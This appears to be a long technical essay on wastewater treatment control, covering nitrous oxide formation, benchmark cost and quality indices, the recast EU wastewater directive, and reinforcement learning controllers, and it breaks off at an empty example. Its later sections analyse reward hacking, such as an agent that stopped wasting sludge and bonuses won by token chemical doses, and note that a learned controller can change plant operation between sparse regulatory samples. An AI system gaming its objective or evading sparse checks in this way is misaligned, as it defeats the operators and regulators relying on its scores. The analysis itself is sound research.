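### How nitrous oxide forms

Per kilogram, nitrous oxide (N₂O) warms the climate about 300 times as much as carbon dioxide. In a treatment plant, it forms during the two processes that remove nitrogen:

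$$\text{nitrification:}\quad \mathrm{NH_4^+ \rightarrow NH_2OH \rightarrow NO_2^- \rightarrow NO_3^-}$$

$$\text{denitrification:}\quad \mathrm{NO_3^- \rightarrow NO_2^- \rightarrow NO \rightarrow N_2O \rightarrow N_2}$$

Two groups of bacteria carry out nitrification. The first turns ammonium into nitrite (NO₂⁻) via hydroxylamine (NH₂OH), and the second turns nitrite into nitrate. Both need oxygen, but a shortage slows the second group more, so nitrite accumulates. This leads to nitrous oxide in two places.

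- In the aerated tanks, bacteria of the first group that are short of oxygen can use nitrite in its place. They convert it to nitric oxide (NO) and then to nitrous oxide.
- In the unaerated tanks, denitrifying bacteria receive the nitrite through the internal recycle. Nitrous oxide is the last intermediate before harmless nitrogen gas, and some of it escapes if the final step cannot keep up.

Air bubbles carry the dissolved gas out of the water and into the atmosphere.

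Too much aeration can also cause nitrous oxide emissions, because surplus oxygen in the internal recycle interrupts denitrification. A shortage of digestible carbon has a similar effect. *Data-driven modelling of nitrous oxide production in wastewater treatment processes* (Huang, 2025) lists hydroxylamine oxidation and chemical reactions that need no bacteria as further pathways.

Removing a kilogram of nitrate nitrogen from the effluent lowers the EQI by 10 units, whichever gas the nitrogen becomes. A kilogram of nitrogen emitted as nitrous oxide has the same warming effect as about 468 kilograms of carbon dioxide.

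### A benchmark plant with greenhouse gases

In *Including greenhouse gas emissions during benchmarking of wastewater treatment plant control strategies* (2011), Flores, Corrominas and colleagues used BSM2G, an extended version of BSM2, to add greenhouse gas emissions to the EQI, the OCI and the time in violation of effluent limits. The 2014 study used BSM2G with a fuller account of nitrous oxide.

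The simulated plant receives 20,648 cubic metres of sewage a day, containing 1,140 kilograms of nitrogen. In the standard model, nitrification and denitrification are single steps. Flores-Alsina and colleagues replaced them with two groups of nitrifying bacteria and denitrification that passes through each intermediate. They also added nitrous oxide production by ammonium-oxidising bacteria. Temperature affects the reaction rates and how much gas stays dissolved.

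The study counts five kinds of emission:

- gases from the treatment tanks, including carbon dioxide from the bacteria and nitrous oxide;
- carbon dioxide from sludge digestion and from burning the biogas;
- emissions from the electricity that the plant buys, after subtracting what it generates;
- emissions from manufacturing the external carbon source;
- carbon dioxide from transporting the sludge and from its decay at the disposal site.

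In the combined gas total, a kilogram of nitrous oxide counts as 298 kilograms of carbon dioxide, and a kilogram of methane counts as 25. The evaluation covers 364 days, as in the standard BSM2 test.

A PI controller held oxygen in the second aerated tank at a set point. The set points compared were 1, 2 and 3 grams per cubic metre, with 2 as the default.

The lowest set point reduced energy use and operating cost, but nitrification became less complete, so effluent quality worsened and nitrite accumulated. Total greenhouse gas emissions rose because the extra nitrous oxide outweighed the savings in carbon dioxide from power generation. At the highest set point, the plant used more electricity but produced cleaner effluent, less nitrous oxide, and lower total emissions.

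Electricity savings had a limited effect on total emissions because most of them came from the plant itself. Off-site sources such as power stations accounted for about 22% of emissions at the default set point and about 15% at the lowest.

In that comparison, the worse EQI gave at least some warning. A second experiment, on the first settling tank, gave none. When this tank removed 66% of the solids instead of 50%, both indices improved. Less organic matter reached the aerated tanks, which saved air, and more reached the digester, which produced more biogas. But the bacteria now had less carbon with which to denitrify, and nitrous oxide emissions increased. Total greenhouse gas emissions hardly changed, because the energy benefits offset the extra nitrous oxide. (The authors note that most plants could reach 66% only by adding chemicals, whose cost and emissions the study does not include.)

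### How much depends on the gas model

In the earlier study by Corominas and colleagues, nitrous oxide came only from denitrification. They tested the same three oxygen set points on a similar plant:

| Oxygen set point (g/m³) | EQI | OCI | Total emissions (kg CO₂ equivalent per m³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,517 | 12,318 | 0.861 |
| 2 | 6,181 | 13,254 | 0.861 |
| 3 | 5,903 | 13,990 | 0.910 |

In this study, the lowest set point did not raise total emissions compared with the default, and the highest set point had the highest total. Both studies found that low oxygen increases nitrous oxide, but they differ on whether the increase outweighs the electricity savings and on which set point has the lowest total emissions.

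The total is so sensitive to nitrous oxide that a small error in the gas model can change the sign of the result. Both studies assume that the plant buys electricity from coal, at 0.94 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, so emitting one kilogram of nitrous oxide cancels the benefit of saving 317 kilowatt-hours. Lowering the set point from 2 to 1 reduces the OCI by 936 units. If all of this is electricity, about 3 kilograms of nitrous oxide a day would cancel the climate benefit. That amount contains 1.9 kilograms of nitrogen, less than 0.2% of the nitrogen that enters the plant.

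As power grids move away from coal, it takes less nitrous oxide to cancel the emissions saved by using less electricity, so the case for saving electricity at the expense of nitrous oxide weakens. At the average European value that Flores-Alsina and colleagues give, 0.462 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, the threshold falls to about 1.5 kilograms of nitrous oxide a day.

A controller that optimises the two indices ignores all of this. With the figures in the table, it would choose a set point of 1 if a pollution unit is priced below 0.70 cost units, 2 if the price is between 0.70 and about 2.6, and 3 if it is higher. These thresholds would stay the same even if nitrous oxide emissions doubled.

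Flores-Alsina and colleagues describe their gas model as still under development. It leaves out the hydroxylamine pathway, which they consider minor. It also predicts lower nitrous oxide emissions in cold weather, but field studies conflict on whether emissions rise or fall in winter. The list of emissions omits the gases from sludge disposal and the methane that escapes at the plant's inlet or from the digester or gas engine.

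The findings have some support from real systems. The paper reports that its results for oxygen, carbon and nitrous oxide match earlier experiments. The same model structure also came fairly close to measurements from a reactor that treats digester liquid, after researchers had adjusted some of the model's parameters. This evidence makes the direction of the effect more credible than its size.

In *Benchmarking strategies to control GHG production and emissions* (2022), Flores-Alsina, Arnell and colleagues again find that local energy savings may increase nitrous oxide, and again note that the results depend on the models' assumptions. Huang rebuilt BSM1 with a greenhouse gas model and trained neural networks to predict nitrous oxide from its simulated monitoring data. A controller that relied on such a network would inherit any errors in the gas model that produced the data.

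Total greenhouse gas emissions would not be a safe objective on their own either. In the study by Corominas and colleagues, stopping the carbon dose produced the lowest emissions, 0.663 kilograms per cubic metre, but also the dirtiest effluent.

### Micropollutants, pathogens, bulking and wear

Micropollutants are substances such as drug residues that can cause harm at very low concentrations. *Directive (EU) 2024/3019 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces the EU's 1991 rules on urban wastewater, describes some as hazardous at micrograms per litre or less.

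Example:

The BSM1 plant discharges a drug residue at 1 microgram per litre, which comes to 18 grams a day at an effluent flow of 18,061 cubic metres a day. If each gram counts as 2 grams of COD, the residue adds about 0.04 units to an EQI of 5,254. Removing all of it would barely change a controller's score.

Neither index has a term for pathogens. Many pathogens attach to particles, so a plant that loses more solids over the weir can release more of them. The directive requires governments to choose health indicators to monitor in sewage, such as the viruses that cause COVID-19, polio and influenza. But the only sampling point it requires is the inlet, because the purpose is to detect infections in the population. Samples taken there cannot show how well the plant removes the viruses.

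A separate rule requires authorities to test for faecal bacteria at both the inlet and the outlet of plants that discharge directly into bathing waters and might cause them to fail bathing standards. The minimum frequency is two samples a year for the largest communities and one every two years for those below 150,000 population equivalents. (A population equivalent is roughly the pollution in one person's sewage.) With so few samples, a change in how the controller runs the plant could go unnoticed for a long time.

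The loss of settling in the earlier example of the low-oxygen policy is sludge bulking, in which filamentous bacteria grow out of the flocs and keep them from packing together. Even a trial of many weeks in BSM1 or BSM2 would not reveal the problem, because the settler uses fixed values for how the sludge settles. Benchmark users can therefore assess the risk of settling problems separately, as Flores-Alsina and colleagues mention in their 2022 chapter, but a controller trained only on the EQI and OCI gets no feedback from that assessment.

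Equipment wear is missing from the OCI because the index charges for energy and not for how the machines use it.

Example:

One controller holds the oxygen transfer coefficient in a tank at 120 per day, while another switches it between 0 and 240 every 15 minutes. Both average 120, and the formula for aeration energy depends only on the average, so it gives the same result for both. In a real plant, the second controller would start and stop the blowers 48 times a day, which can shorten the life of motors and bearings. The control system probably logs every start, so a designer could add a switching penalty to the cost function without a new sensor.

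### How permits decide what plants measure

Plants must measure what their permits require, and these records are often the easiest data to build a reward from. Under the directive, every urban plant of 1,000 p.e. or more needs a permit or must follow general discharge rules. Authorities have to review these at least every ten years. The minimum number of effluent samples depends on the size of the plant:

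| Plant size (p.e.) | Standard pollutants | Micropollutants, where the rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 9,999 | One a month | None specified |
| 10,000 to 49,999 | Two a month | One a month |
| 50,000 to 149,999 | One a week | Two a month |
| 150,000 or more | Two a week | Two a month |

A plant with a load of 100,000 population equivalent (p.e.) needs 52 standard samples a year, while a controller that acts every 15 minutes makes about 35,000 decisions in that time.

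Each standard sample covers 24 hours, and time-based samples for micropollutants cover 48. Samples this long are sensible for estimating the total load, but they hide short peaks. In the ammonium example above, the daily samples from both plants would show 2 grams per cubic metre.

The rules for judging the samples also allow some discharges above the limits. For nitrogen and phosphorus, only the average over the year has to meet the limit, so months below it can offset months above it. For the basic organic pollutants, a plant may fail a certain number of samples. Under normal operation, a failed sample may exceed the limit by up to 100%, or 150% for suspended solids.

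Governments allow this tolerance because incoming sewage varies and laboratory results are not exact. If a human operator follows a fixed routine, a few dozen samples may describe the year quite well. They are a weaker check on a learned controller, which can change how the plant runs between samples.

### What the recast directive adds

The directive covers three effects that the standard indices omit or barely count.

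Authorities must monitor greenhouse gases, including at least carbon dioxide, nitrous oxide and methane, from plants of 10,000 p.e. or more. They can do so "by means of analysis, calculations or modelling where appropriate", so the text does not require gas sensors. The European Commission must establish methods by 2 July 2027. By the end of 2030, member states must set up a data set that lists each gas separately. These provisions do not set a limit on a plant's nitrous oxide emissions.

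*Micropollutants.* An additional stage, called quaternary treatment, is required at 20% of plants of 150,000 p.e. or more by the end of 2033, 60% by 2039 and all of them by 2045. The requirement also extends in stages to communities of 10,000 p.e. or more that discharge into areas where micropollutants pose a risk. This stage usually uses ozone or activated carbon, both of which cost money. If a controller sets the dose, its reward will reflect that cost immediately, while the required samples may show the effect on micropollutants only twice a month.

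Each member state must ensure that its plants of 10,000 p.e. or more together generate renewable energy equal to 20% of the energy they use by the end of 2030, 40% by 2035, 70% by 2040 and 100% by 2045. The directive calls this energy neutrality. Plants also need an energy audit every four years, starting by the end of 2028 for those of 100,000 p.e. or more.

The directive entered into force on 1 January 2025, and most of its provisions must be part of national law by 31 July 2027. The main legal dispute is about who pays for quaternary treatment. The directive requires producers of medicines and cosmetics to cover at least 80% of the cost.

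In February 2026, the EU's General Court dismissed the pharmaceutical industry's challenges to the wastewater payment scheme because the claimants lacked legal standing (Mondaq, *Life Sciences Outlook 2026*). The court did not decide whether the scheme is lawful, and an Irish court has since decided to refer that question to the EU's Court of Justice. European Pharmaceutical Review's *EU court dismisses pharma call to annul disputed wastewater rules* covers the industry's argument that the costs could make cheap medicines harder to obtain. In June 2026, the European Parliament called for a pause in the payment rule, a vote that Weizman and Chiappa (2026) describe as symbolic in *EU lawmakers back wastewater cleanup rules suspension in right-wing alliance*.

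Poland has brought its own case before the Court of Justice. Rzeczpospolita's *Rzecznik TSUE przyłącza się do zastrzeżeń Polski w sprawie dyrektywy ściekowej* (2026) reports that on 3 September 2026 Advocate General Juliane Kokott, who advises the court, proposed annulling the 80% rule and the annex listing the products concerned. Her opinion does not bind the judges, who had not ruled when taz published *Verursacherprinzip beim EuGH* the following week.

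The Commission attributes 92% of the toxic load from micropollutants to medicines and cosmetics. According to taz, Kokott found that the EU institutions' figure for the toxic load could not be verified because references were missing. She also objected that they had attributed some substances entirely to cosmetics, although those substances have many other uses. A designer who wants to add micropollutants to a reward faces the same difficulty, because setting a penalty per gram requires reliable data on which substances are present and how toxic they are.

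The proposed annulment concerns the payment scheme. It would leave the requirements for greenhouse gas monitoring and energy neutrality in place.

### Whether the energy target conflicts with nitrous oxide control

The energy target can conflict with nitrous oxide control, depending on how a plant contributes to the target. Solar panels reduce the gap between energy use and production without affecting the bacteria. Aerating less and producing more biogas also reduce the gap, but in the 2014 simulations, lowering the oxygen set point and removing more solids before the aerated tanks each increased nitrous oxide.

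The EU legislators acknowledged the problem in the directive's introduction, which states that efforts to reach energy neutrality "should not lead to an increase in emissions of methane or nitrous oxide". Such statements guide the interpretation of EU law but do not create obligations on their own. The binding article on energy audits requires audits to look for energy savings "while reducing GHG emissions", which gives auditors a reason to examine aeration more carefully. Because the energy target is national, governments can also rely on solar power and avoid reducing aeration at plants where low oxygen would be risky.

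Whether a plant's reports capture a rise in nitrous oxide will depend largely on the monitoring methods that the Commission adopts in 2027. If a plant is allowed to calculate its nitrous oxide by multiplying the incoming nitrogen by a fixed factor, lowering the oxygen set point will reduce electricity use without changing the calculated nitrous oxide, because the incoming nitrogen stays the same. The plant would report lower total emissions even if its real emissions had risen, and a controller trained on the reported total would learn to keep oxygen low. A method based on gas measurements would detect the increase if the plant sampled often enough. The directive requires the Commission to examine by the end of 2033 whether measurements should become compulsory.

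## How learned controllers exploit the indices

Henry Croll, Kaoru Ikuma, Say Kee Ong and Soumik Sarkar trained RL agents, which are programs that learn a policy, on the BSM1 cost function. The agent that lowered the cost most did so by removing almost no sludge from the plant, and its effluent exceeded the benchmark's limits.

### The Croll experiments

The team linked BSM1, running in the commercial simulator SUMO, to standard Python software for RL. The reward was the BSM1 cost function "with variations", which penalized aeration, mixing, pumping, sludge disposal and the mass of pollutants in the effluent.

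The first experiment compared four common algorithms:

- deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the future reward of each action on a fixed list and takes the one with the highest estimate;
- proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy directly, in small steps;
- advantage actor-critic (A2C) trains the policy alongside a second network that estimates how much reward will follow from each state;
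- twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3) chooses from a continuous range of actions and keeps two estimates of future reward. It relies on the lower one, so a chance overestimate has less influence.

Each agent controlled only the oxygen set point for the three aerated tanks. According to *Understanding the potential for reinforcement learning based WRRF control optimization*, A2C and TD3 produced agents that met the effluent limits, but DQN and PPO did not. The journal paper, *Systematic Performance Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023), reports that every algorithm except TD3 generally performed poorly, including A2C. With the best choice of measurements, TD3 used 14.3% less energy for aeration and pumping than the benchmark's default control. It also outperformed ammonia-based aeration control, in which a conventional controller adjusts the air supply according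 to the measured ammonium.

The effect on total cost was much smaller, at 1.8%. Aeration and pumping make up less than a quarter of the OCI in the steady-state example, so even a large energy saving has a limited effect on the total. The team therefore gave TD3 agents more control handles in Scenarios 2 to 4. The conference abstract reports these results:

| Scenario | Handles under the agent's control | Cost reduction | Effluent limits |
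|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oxygen set point | 1.8% | Met |
| 3 | Seven handles | 8.1% | Met |
| 4 | Sludge wasting as well | 11.5% | Broken |

*Unified control of diverse actions in a wastewater treatment activated sludge system* (2024) reports an 8.3% improvement with seven handles, worth $40,200 a year after the cost of extra sensors. It gives no separate figure for Scenario 2 and says that control of sludge wasting "remains a challenge".

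In Scenario 4, the agent "effectively ceased all sludge wasting". This avoided disposal, the largest item in the operating cost, but increased pollution charges. Croll and colleagues conclude that the BSM1 cost function may undervalue effluent pollution, and that reward functions need to reflect regulatory limits accurately. This is reward hacking in the strict sense, because the score improved while the plant stopped meeting the standards it exists to meet.

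DQN and PPO also broke the limits in Scenario 1, but they seem to have done so because they failed to learn the task, whereas the agent in Scenario 4 learned its task well and achieved the lowest cost of all.

### Why it paid to stop wasting sludge

The team's abstracts do not state the price of a unit of pollution, the length of a training run, or whether the reward penalized sludge that stayed in the tanks. Either of two faults could therefore explain the result.

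*The penalty for pollution was too low.* If the reward used the official sludge formula, losing sludge over the weir would have lowered the cost, as long as each pollution unit added less than about 0.755 cost units, the threshold calculated earlier. Storing sludge would not have lowered it.

If the reward penalized sludge removal but not storage, then under almost any pollution penalty the controller would have increased its reward by stopping removal, for as long as the solids stayed in the tanks.

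Part of the saving may also have been real. Sludge decays more the longer a plant keeps it, which leaves less to dispose of, and the plant also retains more nitrifying bacteria.

Even if a pollution unit cost as much as 3.3 cost units, sludge disposal would make up more than a third of the combined cost in the steady-state example. Yet the agent in Scenario 4 gained only 3.4 percentage points over the one in Scenario 3, so other charges must have cancelled most of what it saved on disposal. The team states that the agent incurred pollution charges instead, which supports the first explanation but does not rule out the second.

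A plant that never wastes sludge is bound to break the limits eventually.

Example:

The sewage entering BSM1 contains 51.2 grams of COD per cubic metre in particles that no process in the model breaks down, according to the tables of Alex and colleagues. At the model's ratio of 0.75 grams of solids per gram of this COD, that is 38.4 grams of solids per cubic metre. If no sludge is wasted, these particles can leave only over the weir. Once the tanks can hold no more solids, the effluent must carry an average of at least 38.4 grams per cubic metre, which is above the suspended solids limit of 30, however the controller adjusts air, recycle or chemicals.

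### Oxygen set points that swing between extremes

The A2C agent in Scenario 1 met the effluent limits but tended to alternate between very low and very high oxygen set points. Croll and colleagues rejected its policy as impractical because the swings would wear out equipment. The TD3 agent, which also controlled the oxygen set point, behaved much like ammonia-based control.

The cost function did not penalize wear, so neither agent was trained to avoid the swings. Only one of them produced the pattern, which shows that the choice of algorithm can determine which omitted harm occurs.

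Alex and colleagues ask BSM1 users to report the variance of the changes in each control handle, as an indication of wear on pumps and aeration devices. In the earlier example of a controller that switches the oxygen transfer coefficient between 0 and 240 every 15 minutes, every change is +240 or −240, so the variance is 57,600. The variance is zero for the controller that holds the coefficient at 120.

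### The effect of adding a control handle

When the agent did not control the waste flow, it had only indirect influence on how much sludge the plant removed, so a wrong price for sludge could do little damage. Once the agent controlled that flow, the same price could determine its whole strategy. Good results in Scenarios 1 and 3 were therefore weak evidence that the reward was safe for Scenario 4.

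A designer who lets the controller adjust another variable needs to recheck every weight in the reward, including those that caused no trouble before. Adding the variable may also help less than the headline figure suggests. In these experiments, about 70% of the largest saving was available without controlling sludge wasting.

### Training that gives too little weight to later costs

A seven-day training run can end before damage to the sludge appears. A longer run may not solve this, because the discount factor γ reduces the weight of later costs.

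Example:

If a controller acts every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day, and its designer sets the discount factor γ to 0.99, a common default, a cost one day later has a weight of 0.99⁹⁶, or about 0.38. After a week, the weight is 0.99⁶⁷², or about 0.001. Disposing of a kilogram of sludge therefore costs 5 units today but only about 0.006 if the controller can postpone it for a week.

A γ of 0.999 would raise the weight after a week to about one half. Penalizing sludge as it accumulates, as the official formula does, removes the gain from postponement at any γ. Other slow damage, such as bulking, would still need its own term and a model that can simulate it.

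### Errors in a learned simulator

The equations of BSM1 conserve mass, so sludge cannot disappear from the simulation. Many real plants have no such model, but their engineers can train a neural network on operating records and use it as the simulator. The RL algorithm then searches for actions that score well in the network's predictions, including some that score well only because the predictions are wrong.

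The more dosing plans a controller compares in a simulator, the more the simulator tends to overrate the one it picks. Suppose 100 plans are equally good in reality and the simulator's errors for them are independent and normally distributed. The plan with the highest predicted score will look about 2.5 standard deviations better than it is. With ten plans, the figure is about 1.5.

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Dosing Optimization*, the study of a plant in northern China, used such a simulator. Its 227 records cover January to mid-August 2025. In cross-validation, which tests a model on records held back from training, the network accounted for an average of 34% of the variation in the effluent. On one of the five test sets, its predictions were slightly worse than using the average.

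The network predicts the effluent but none of the plant's state variables. In the virtual plant, therefore, a dose given today has no effect on tomorrow's sludge, and prolonged iron dosing cannot harm the bacteria.

#### What the dosing reward encourages

The basic reward in the dosing study is

$$R_{\text{base}} = 100 - 1.5\,\mathrm{COD} - 2\,\mathrm{TN} - 3\,\mathrm{TP} - \mathrm{SS} - 10\,u_{\mathrm{PAM}} - 5\,u_{\mathrm{PFS}}$$

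TN and TP are total nitrogen and total phosphorus in the effluent, in grams per cubic metre. *u*_PAM is the polymer dose in kilograms a day, and *u*_PFS is the iron salt dose in tonnes a day. In the paper, the relative importance of nitrogen comes partly from the EQI weights, and phosphorus has the largest coefficient of the four pollutants.

Even so, the phosphorus term is too small to pay for the iron.

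Example:

Each tonne of iron salt used per day carries a penalty of 5 points. To offset this through the phosphorus term, the salt would have to lower phosphorus by 1.67 grams per cubic metre, or 130 kilograms a day at the plant's average flow of about 77,700 cubic metres a day. The paper recommends 1.5 to 2.5 atoms of iron for each atom of phosphorus. Even if iron makes up 30% of the salt, a generous assumption, a tonne can bind at most about 111 kilograms of phosphorus at that ratio, less than the 130 kilograms required.

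The agent's main reason to dose for phosphorus is therefore a separate bonus of 10 points, which it receives whenever the iron dose is above zero and phosphorus is below 0.25 grams per cubic metre. A similar bonus applies to the polymer when suspended solids are below 5. The paper presents these bonuses as protection against near-zero dosing because the agent earns them only when dosing verifiably removes pollutants. But the formula requires only a dose above zero and a low concentration, so the agent can earn a bonus even if the chemical did not lower the concentration.

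Suppose bacteria have already reduced phosphorus to 0.2. The agent gets no bonus if it adds no iron, but adding one kilogram a day earns it 10 points for a penalty of 0.005. A larger dose gains almost nothing more, apart from any effect on the other pollutants.

The two best policies settled on what the paper calls a "minimum dose" strategy. They used 0.096 kilograms of polymer and 0.14 tonnes of iron salt a day, while the plant's records show iron salt doses of up to 7.5 tonnes. The lower charge for chemicals accounts for about 7 of the 9 points by which they beat the conventional dosing rule.

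Other terms were meant to keep the process stable. The agent loses points when the sludge settles poorly, when oxygen is very low, or when the sewage has too little carbon for denitrification. The dose does not affect any of these conditions in the virtual plant, so the basic penalty is the same whatever the agent does. Only the additional penalties for poor effluent when these conditions occur can influence the policy.

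#### Whether the dosing study tested for exploitation

The study tested its policies under heavier pollution but did not test whether they exploited errors in the simulator. Its shock test raised the incoming pollutants by 30% and then by 50%:

| Incoming pollution | RL: chemical cost (points) | RL: cases within limits | Conventional rule: chemical cost (points) | Conventional rule: cases within limits |
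|---|---|---|---|---|
| +30% | 1.60 | 88% | 11.27 | 80% |
| +50% | 1.38 | 84% | 12.92 | 78% |

Under normal conditions, the RL policy's chemical cost was 1.66, and the policy used less chemical as the sewage became dirtier. The paper interprets the results as evidence of a larger safety margin and argues that heavy dosing becomes counterproductive under high loads.

The network may also have learned a misleading pattern. If operators used more chemicals on difficult days, the records would link high doses with poor effluent, even where the chemicals helped. Including incoming pollution as an input should correct for some of this, but 227 records are few for separating its effect from that of the chemicals. The reward could also explain the falling doses, because adding iron does little to increase it when the phosphorus bonus is out of reach.

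All of these tests, and another that changed the reward weights by 20%, ran in the virtual plant where the policies were trained. Cross-validation does not make up for the lack of an independent test, because it measures errors on the doses that operators chose, and a policy may choose doses that are rare in the records. The paper acknowledges that its policies could underestimate the risk of low dosing if the records contain no cases in which low doses made the plant unstable.

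The study had also fitted a random forest, another type of prediction model, to the same data, and its average error was slightly lower than the network's. The authors preferred the network partly because the forest is not differentiable, although none of their three RL algorithms needs a differentiable simulator. Using the forest as a second simulator to score the finished policies would have taken little extra work. A large drop in score would have suggested that the policies relied on errors specific to the network, but the check could have missed errors that both models picked up from the data.

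#### A Danish agent that used more chemicals

A different set of prices led to the opposite result in Denmark. Mohammadi, Ortiz-Arroyo and colleagues (2024), in *Application of Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms in Optimizing Wastewater Treatment*, trained agents to dose an iron salt and an aluminium salt at a plant in Kolding. Their simulator was a neural network for time series, trained on two years of data. The reward was

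$$r = -(C_{\mathrm{Fe}} + C_{\mathrm{Al}} + T)(1 + P)$$

The first two terms are the costs of the salts, *T* is the Danish tax of about 184 kroner per kilogram of phosphorus, and *P* is a penalty that rises steeply above the target concentration.

In the simulator, average phosphorus was 0.62 grams per cubic metre under the best agent and 0.98 under the plant's existing controller, and the agent's total costs were 9% lower. The agent spent more on the iron salt (807 kroner, up from 149) and less on the aluminium salt (267, down from 354). At the prices in the paper, that spending corresponds to about 4,100 litres of chemicals for the agent and about 850 for the existing controller. The paper's results therefore show higher chemical use for this agent, although its text reports an overall reduction under the learned policies.

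Dosing more iron salt improved the reward because the salt costs only 0.20 kroner a litre. The reward omits the additional sludge that metal salts produce and any effect on the bacteria. More dosing may still be right for the river, but we cannot judge that from a score that leaves out these effects.

The comparison also favours the agents, because only they could respond to the simulated phosphorus. Mohammadi and colleagues could not run the existing controller in the simulator, so they replayed its historical doses.

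The paper also gives a simpler penalty that was not used in the study. Above the target, this formula sets *P* to −100*T*. When the tax for a time step exceeds 0.01 kroner, 1 + *P* is negative, so the reward becomes positive and grows as costs rise. The formula may be a misprint, but an agent trained on it as printed would learn to exceed the phosphorus target.

### Comparing rewards in other wastewater studies

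Researchers can spot a harmful trade-off more easily if they report quantities that the agent was not trained to improve. *Optimizing Control of Wastewater Treatment Plant With Reinforcement Learning* reports such quantities for a TD3 agent that controls aeration in three tanks of BSM1. The study tests two rewards in four kinds of weather and examines sixteen metrics.

| Study | Rewarded or penalised | Reported but not directly rewarded |
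|---|---|---|
| *Optimizing Control of Wastewater Treatment Plant With Reinforcement Learning* | Total nitrogen and aerobic conditions; one version adds aeration energy | Overall cost index |
| *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Dosing Optimization* | Four effluent pollutants, two chemicals, and conditions such as poor settling | Share of cases that meet all effluent limits |
| Mohammadi and colleagues | Cost of two metal salts, phosphorus tax, excess phosphorus | None: every figure in the results table is part of the reward or follows from it |

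With the Danish reward, a reader has to calculate the increase in chemical use from the costs and prices. Harm to the sludge would not show up, because the results contain no measurement of it.

A reward can also include a specific warning sign. *Reinforcement-Learning-Enabled Supervisory Control of a Full-Scale Anaerobic Digestion Facility* concerns a digester, in which bacteria turn sludge into biogas. The core of its reward is

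$$r_t = B_t - 2\cdot \mathbf{1}(\text{unstable})$$

*B* is daily biogas production, measured in standard deviations from its average. The indicator equals 1 if the pH is below 6.8 or above 8.0, or if the ratio of acids to alkalinity exceeds 0.3. The full reward also has terms for smooth feeding and the digester's load.

The factor of 2 is meant to discourage policies that produce more gas at the expense of stability. For a single day, however, the core formula still favours instability if it raises gas production by more than two standard deviations. The penalty is also the same for a pH of 6.7 as for a pH of 5, although the second is much more dangerous. An agent that looks far enough ahead may avoid such days because a failed digester produces little gas later. This again depends on γ and on how well the simulator represents failure.

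### Whether limits and interlocks would be enough

One objection to the Croll result is that it could happen only in a benchmark, because real plants have discharge permits, operators and interlocks, which automatically keep equipment within safe conditions. The benchmark's documentation also advises against manipulating the waste flow.

The objection is partly right. A minimum waste flow would have ruled out the policy in Scenario 4, and the agent with seven handles met the limits without controlling sludge wasting. The failure was also easy to detect, because benchmark users routinely report effluent violations.

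A limit on an agent's actions has to match the harm it is meant to prevent. Processing Magazine's *control of activated sludge including troubleshooting* advises operators who need to reduce sludge wasting to do so by less than 10% a day. If an engineer turned this advice into an interlock, an agent could still cut the waste flow to 48% of its original value within a week and to 11% within three weeks. The interlock would give operators more time to notice the reduction but would not prevent it.

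A minimum flow is stronger, but it doesn't change the weights in the index. If retaining sludge still improves the score, the agent will tend to stay at the minimum, so whoever sets the minimum in effect chooses how the plant runs. Effluent limits have the same problem, since a controller can improve its score by letting pollution rise almost to the limit. Including limits in training is a separate technique with its own difficulties.

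In the dosing study, the problem also occurred outside the standard benchmarks. The reward and simulator were designed around a real plant, with explicit penalties for unsafe conditions, but the bonuses still favoured tiny doses. The study provides no evidence of damage at that plant because the policies never ran there. The Croll agents also ran only in simulation.

### Whether any optimiser would do the same

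Another objection is that the fault lies in the score, so a controller without any learning would exploit it too. This is largely correct when a term is wrongly weighted. In *Learning-based data-enabled economic predictive control with convex optimization for nonlinear systems*, spilling solids does not improve the controller's score, but only because the factor for operating cost is as low as 0.3. With a factor of 2, a pollution unit would be worth only 0.5 cost units, and spilling would improve the score whichever algorithm did the optimising.

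Controllers that don't use RL can also adjust many control inputs. *Predictive control of wastewater treatment plants as energy-autonomous water resource recovery facilities* (2025) describes a predictive controller for BSM2 with 14 inputs.

The choice of method still matters. The A2C and TD3 agents both controlled the oxygen set point in the same simulated plant, but only the A2C agent swung it between extremes. Engineers can also correct a wrong weight in the objective more easily in a predictive controller than in a trained RL policy, which usually needs retraining. None of these studies directly compares predictive control and RL using the same reward and the same control variables, including sludge wasting.

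People respond to the same incentive. *The effect of high solid retention times in activated sludge reactors*, a study of operating costs at the Mitchells Plain plant in Cape Town, describes plants that avoid handling large quantities of waste by keeping sludge far longer than treatment requires. Possible reasons include broken sludge equipment, a lack of disposal options and the price of chemicals. This reduces wasting and pumping, but the older sludge needs more oxygen. Supplying it uses more electricity, and the effluent may worsen if the blowers cannot keep up.

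Operators at such a plant can at least notice the side effects. Processing Magazine lists ash-like material on the surface of the settler as a possible sign of old sludge. An agent can respond to that sign only if a sensor detects it and the reward function penalizes it.

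## When a better score means a worse outcome

Lowering a controller's measured cost can improve results for a long time before further reductions start to do harm. In the experiments by Croll and colleagues, many cost terms and several control handles changed at once, which makes the turning point hard to see. An invented plant with a single control handle is easier to follow.

### An invented example: oxygen and nitrous oxide

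Suppose a plant's climate footprint depends only on the oxygen set point *d*, in grams per cubic metre:

$$F(d) = 100\,d + 600\,\max(0,\ 1.5-d)$$

The first term is the energy used for aeration. The second is nitrous oxide, which forms only when the set point is below 1.5. The controller's proxy objective includes the energy but omits the nitrous oxide.

| Oxygen set point | Energy | Nitrous oxide | Total footprint |
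|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 350 | 0 | 350 |
| 2.5 | 250 | 0 | 250 |
| 1.5 | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| 1.3 | 130 | 120 | 250 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 420 | 500 |

As the set point drops from 3.5 to 1.5, energy and footprint fall together. Below 1.5, lowering the set point by another 0.1 saves 10 units of energy but adds 60 units of nitrous oxide. Moving from 2.5 to 0.8 cuts the energy term from 250 to 80 but doubles the footprint from 250 to 500. A controller free to go lower would set it to zero, where the footprint is 900.

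If operators have always kept the set point between 1.5 and 3.5, every energy saving in their records will have reduced the footprint. The records don't cover a set point of 0.8, so operators can't learn from them that this pattern may not hold there.

All the numbers are made up, but one feature of the example comes from the 2014 simulations by Flores-Alsina and colleagues, in which the extra nitrous oxide at low oxygen outweighed the savings in electricity.

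### Paying only for measurable work

Economists met the same problem in employment contracts. Holmström and Milgrom (1991) showed that people shift their effort towards the tasks their employer can measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) treats this as the foundational result.

Example:

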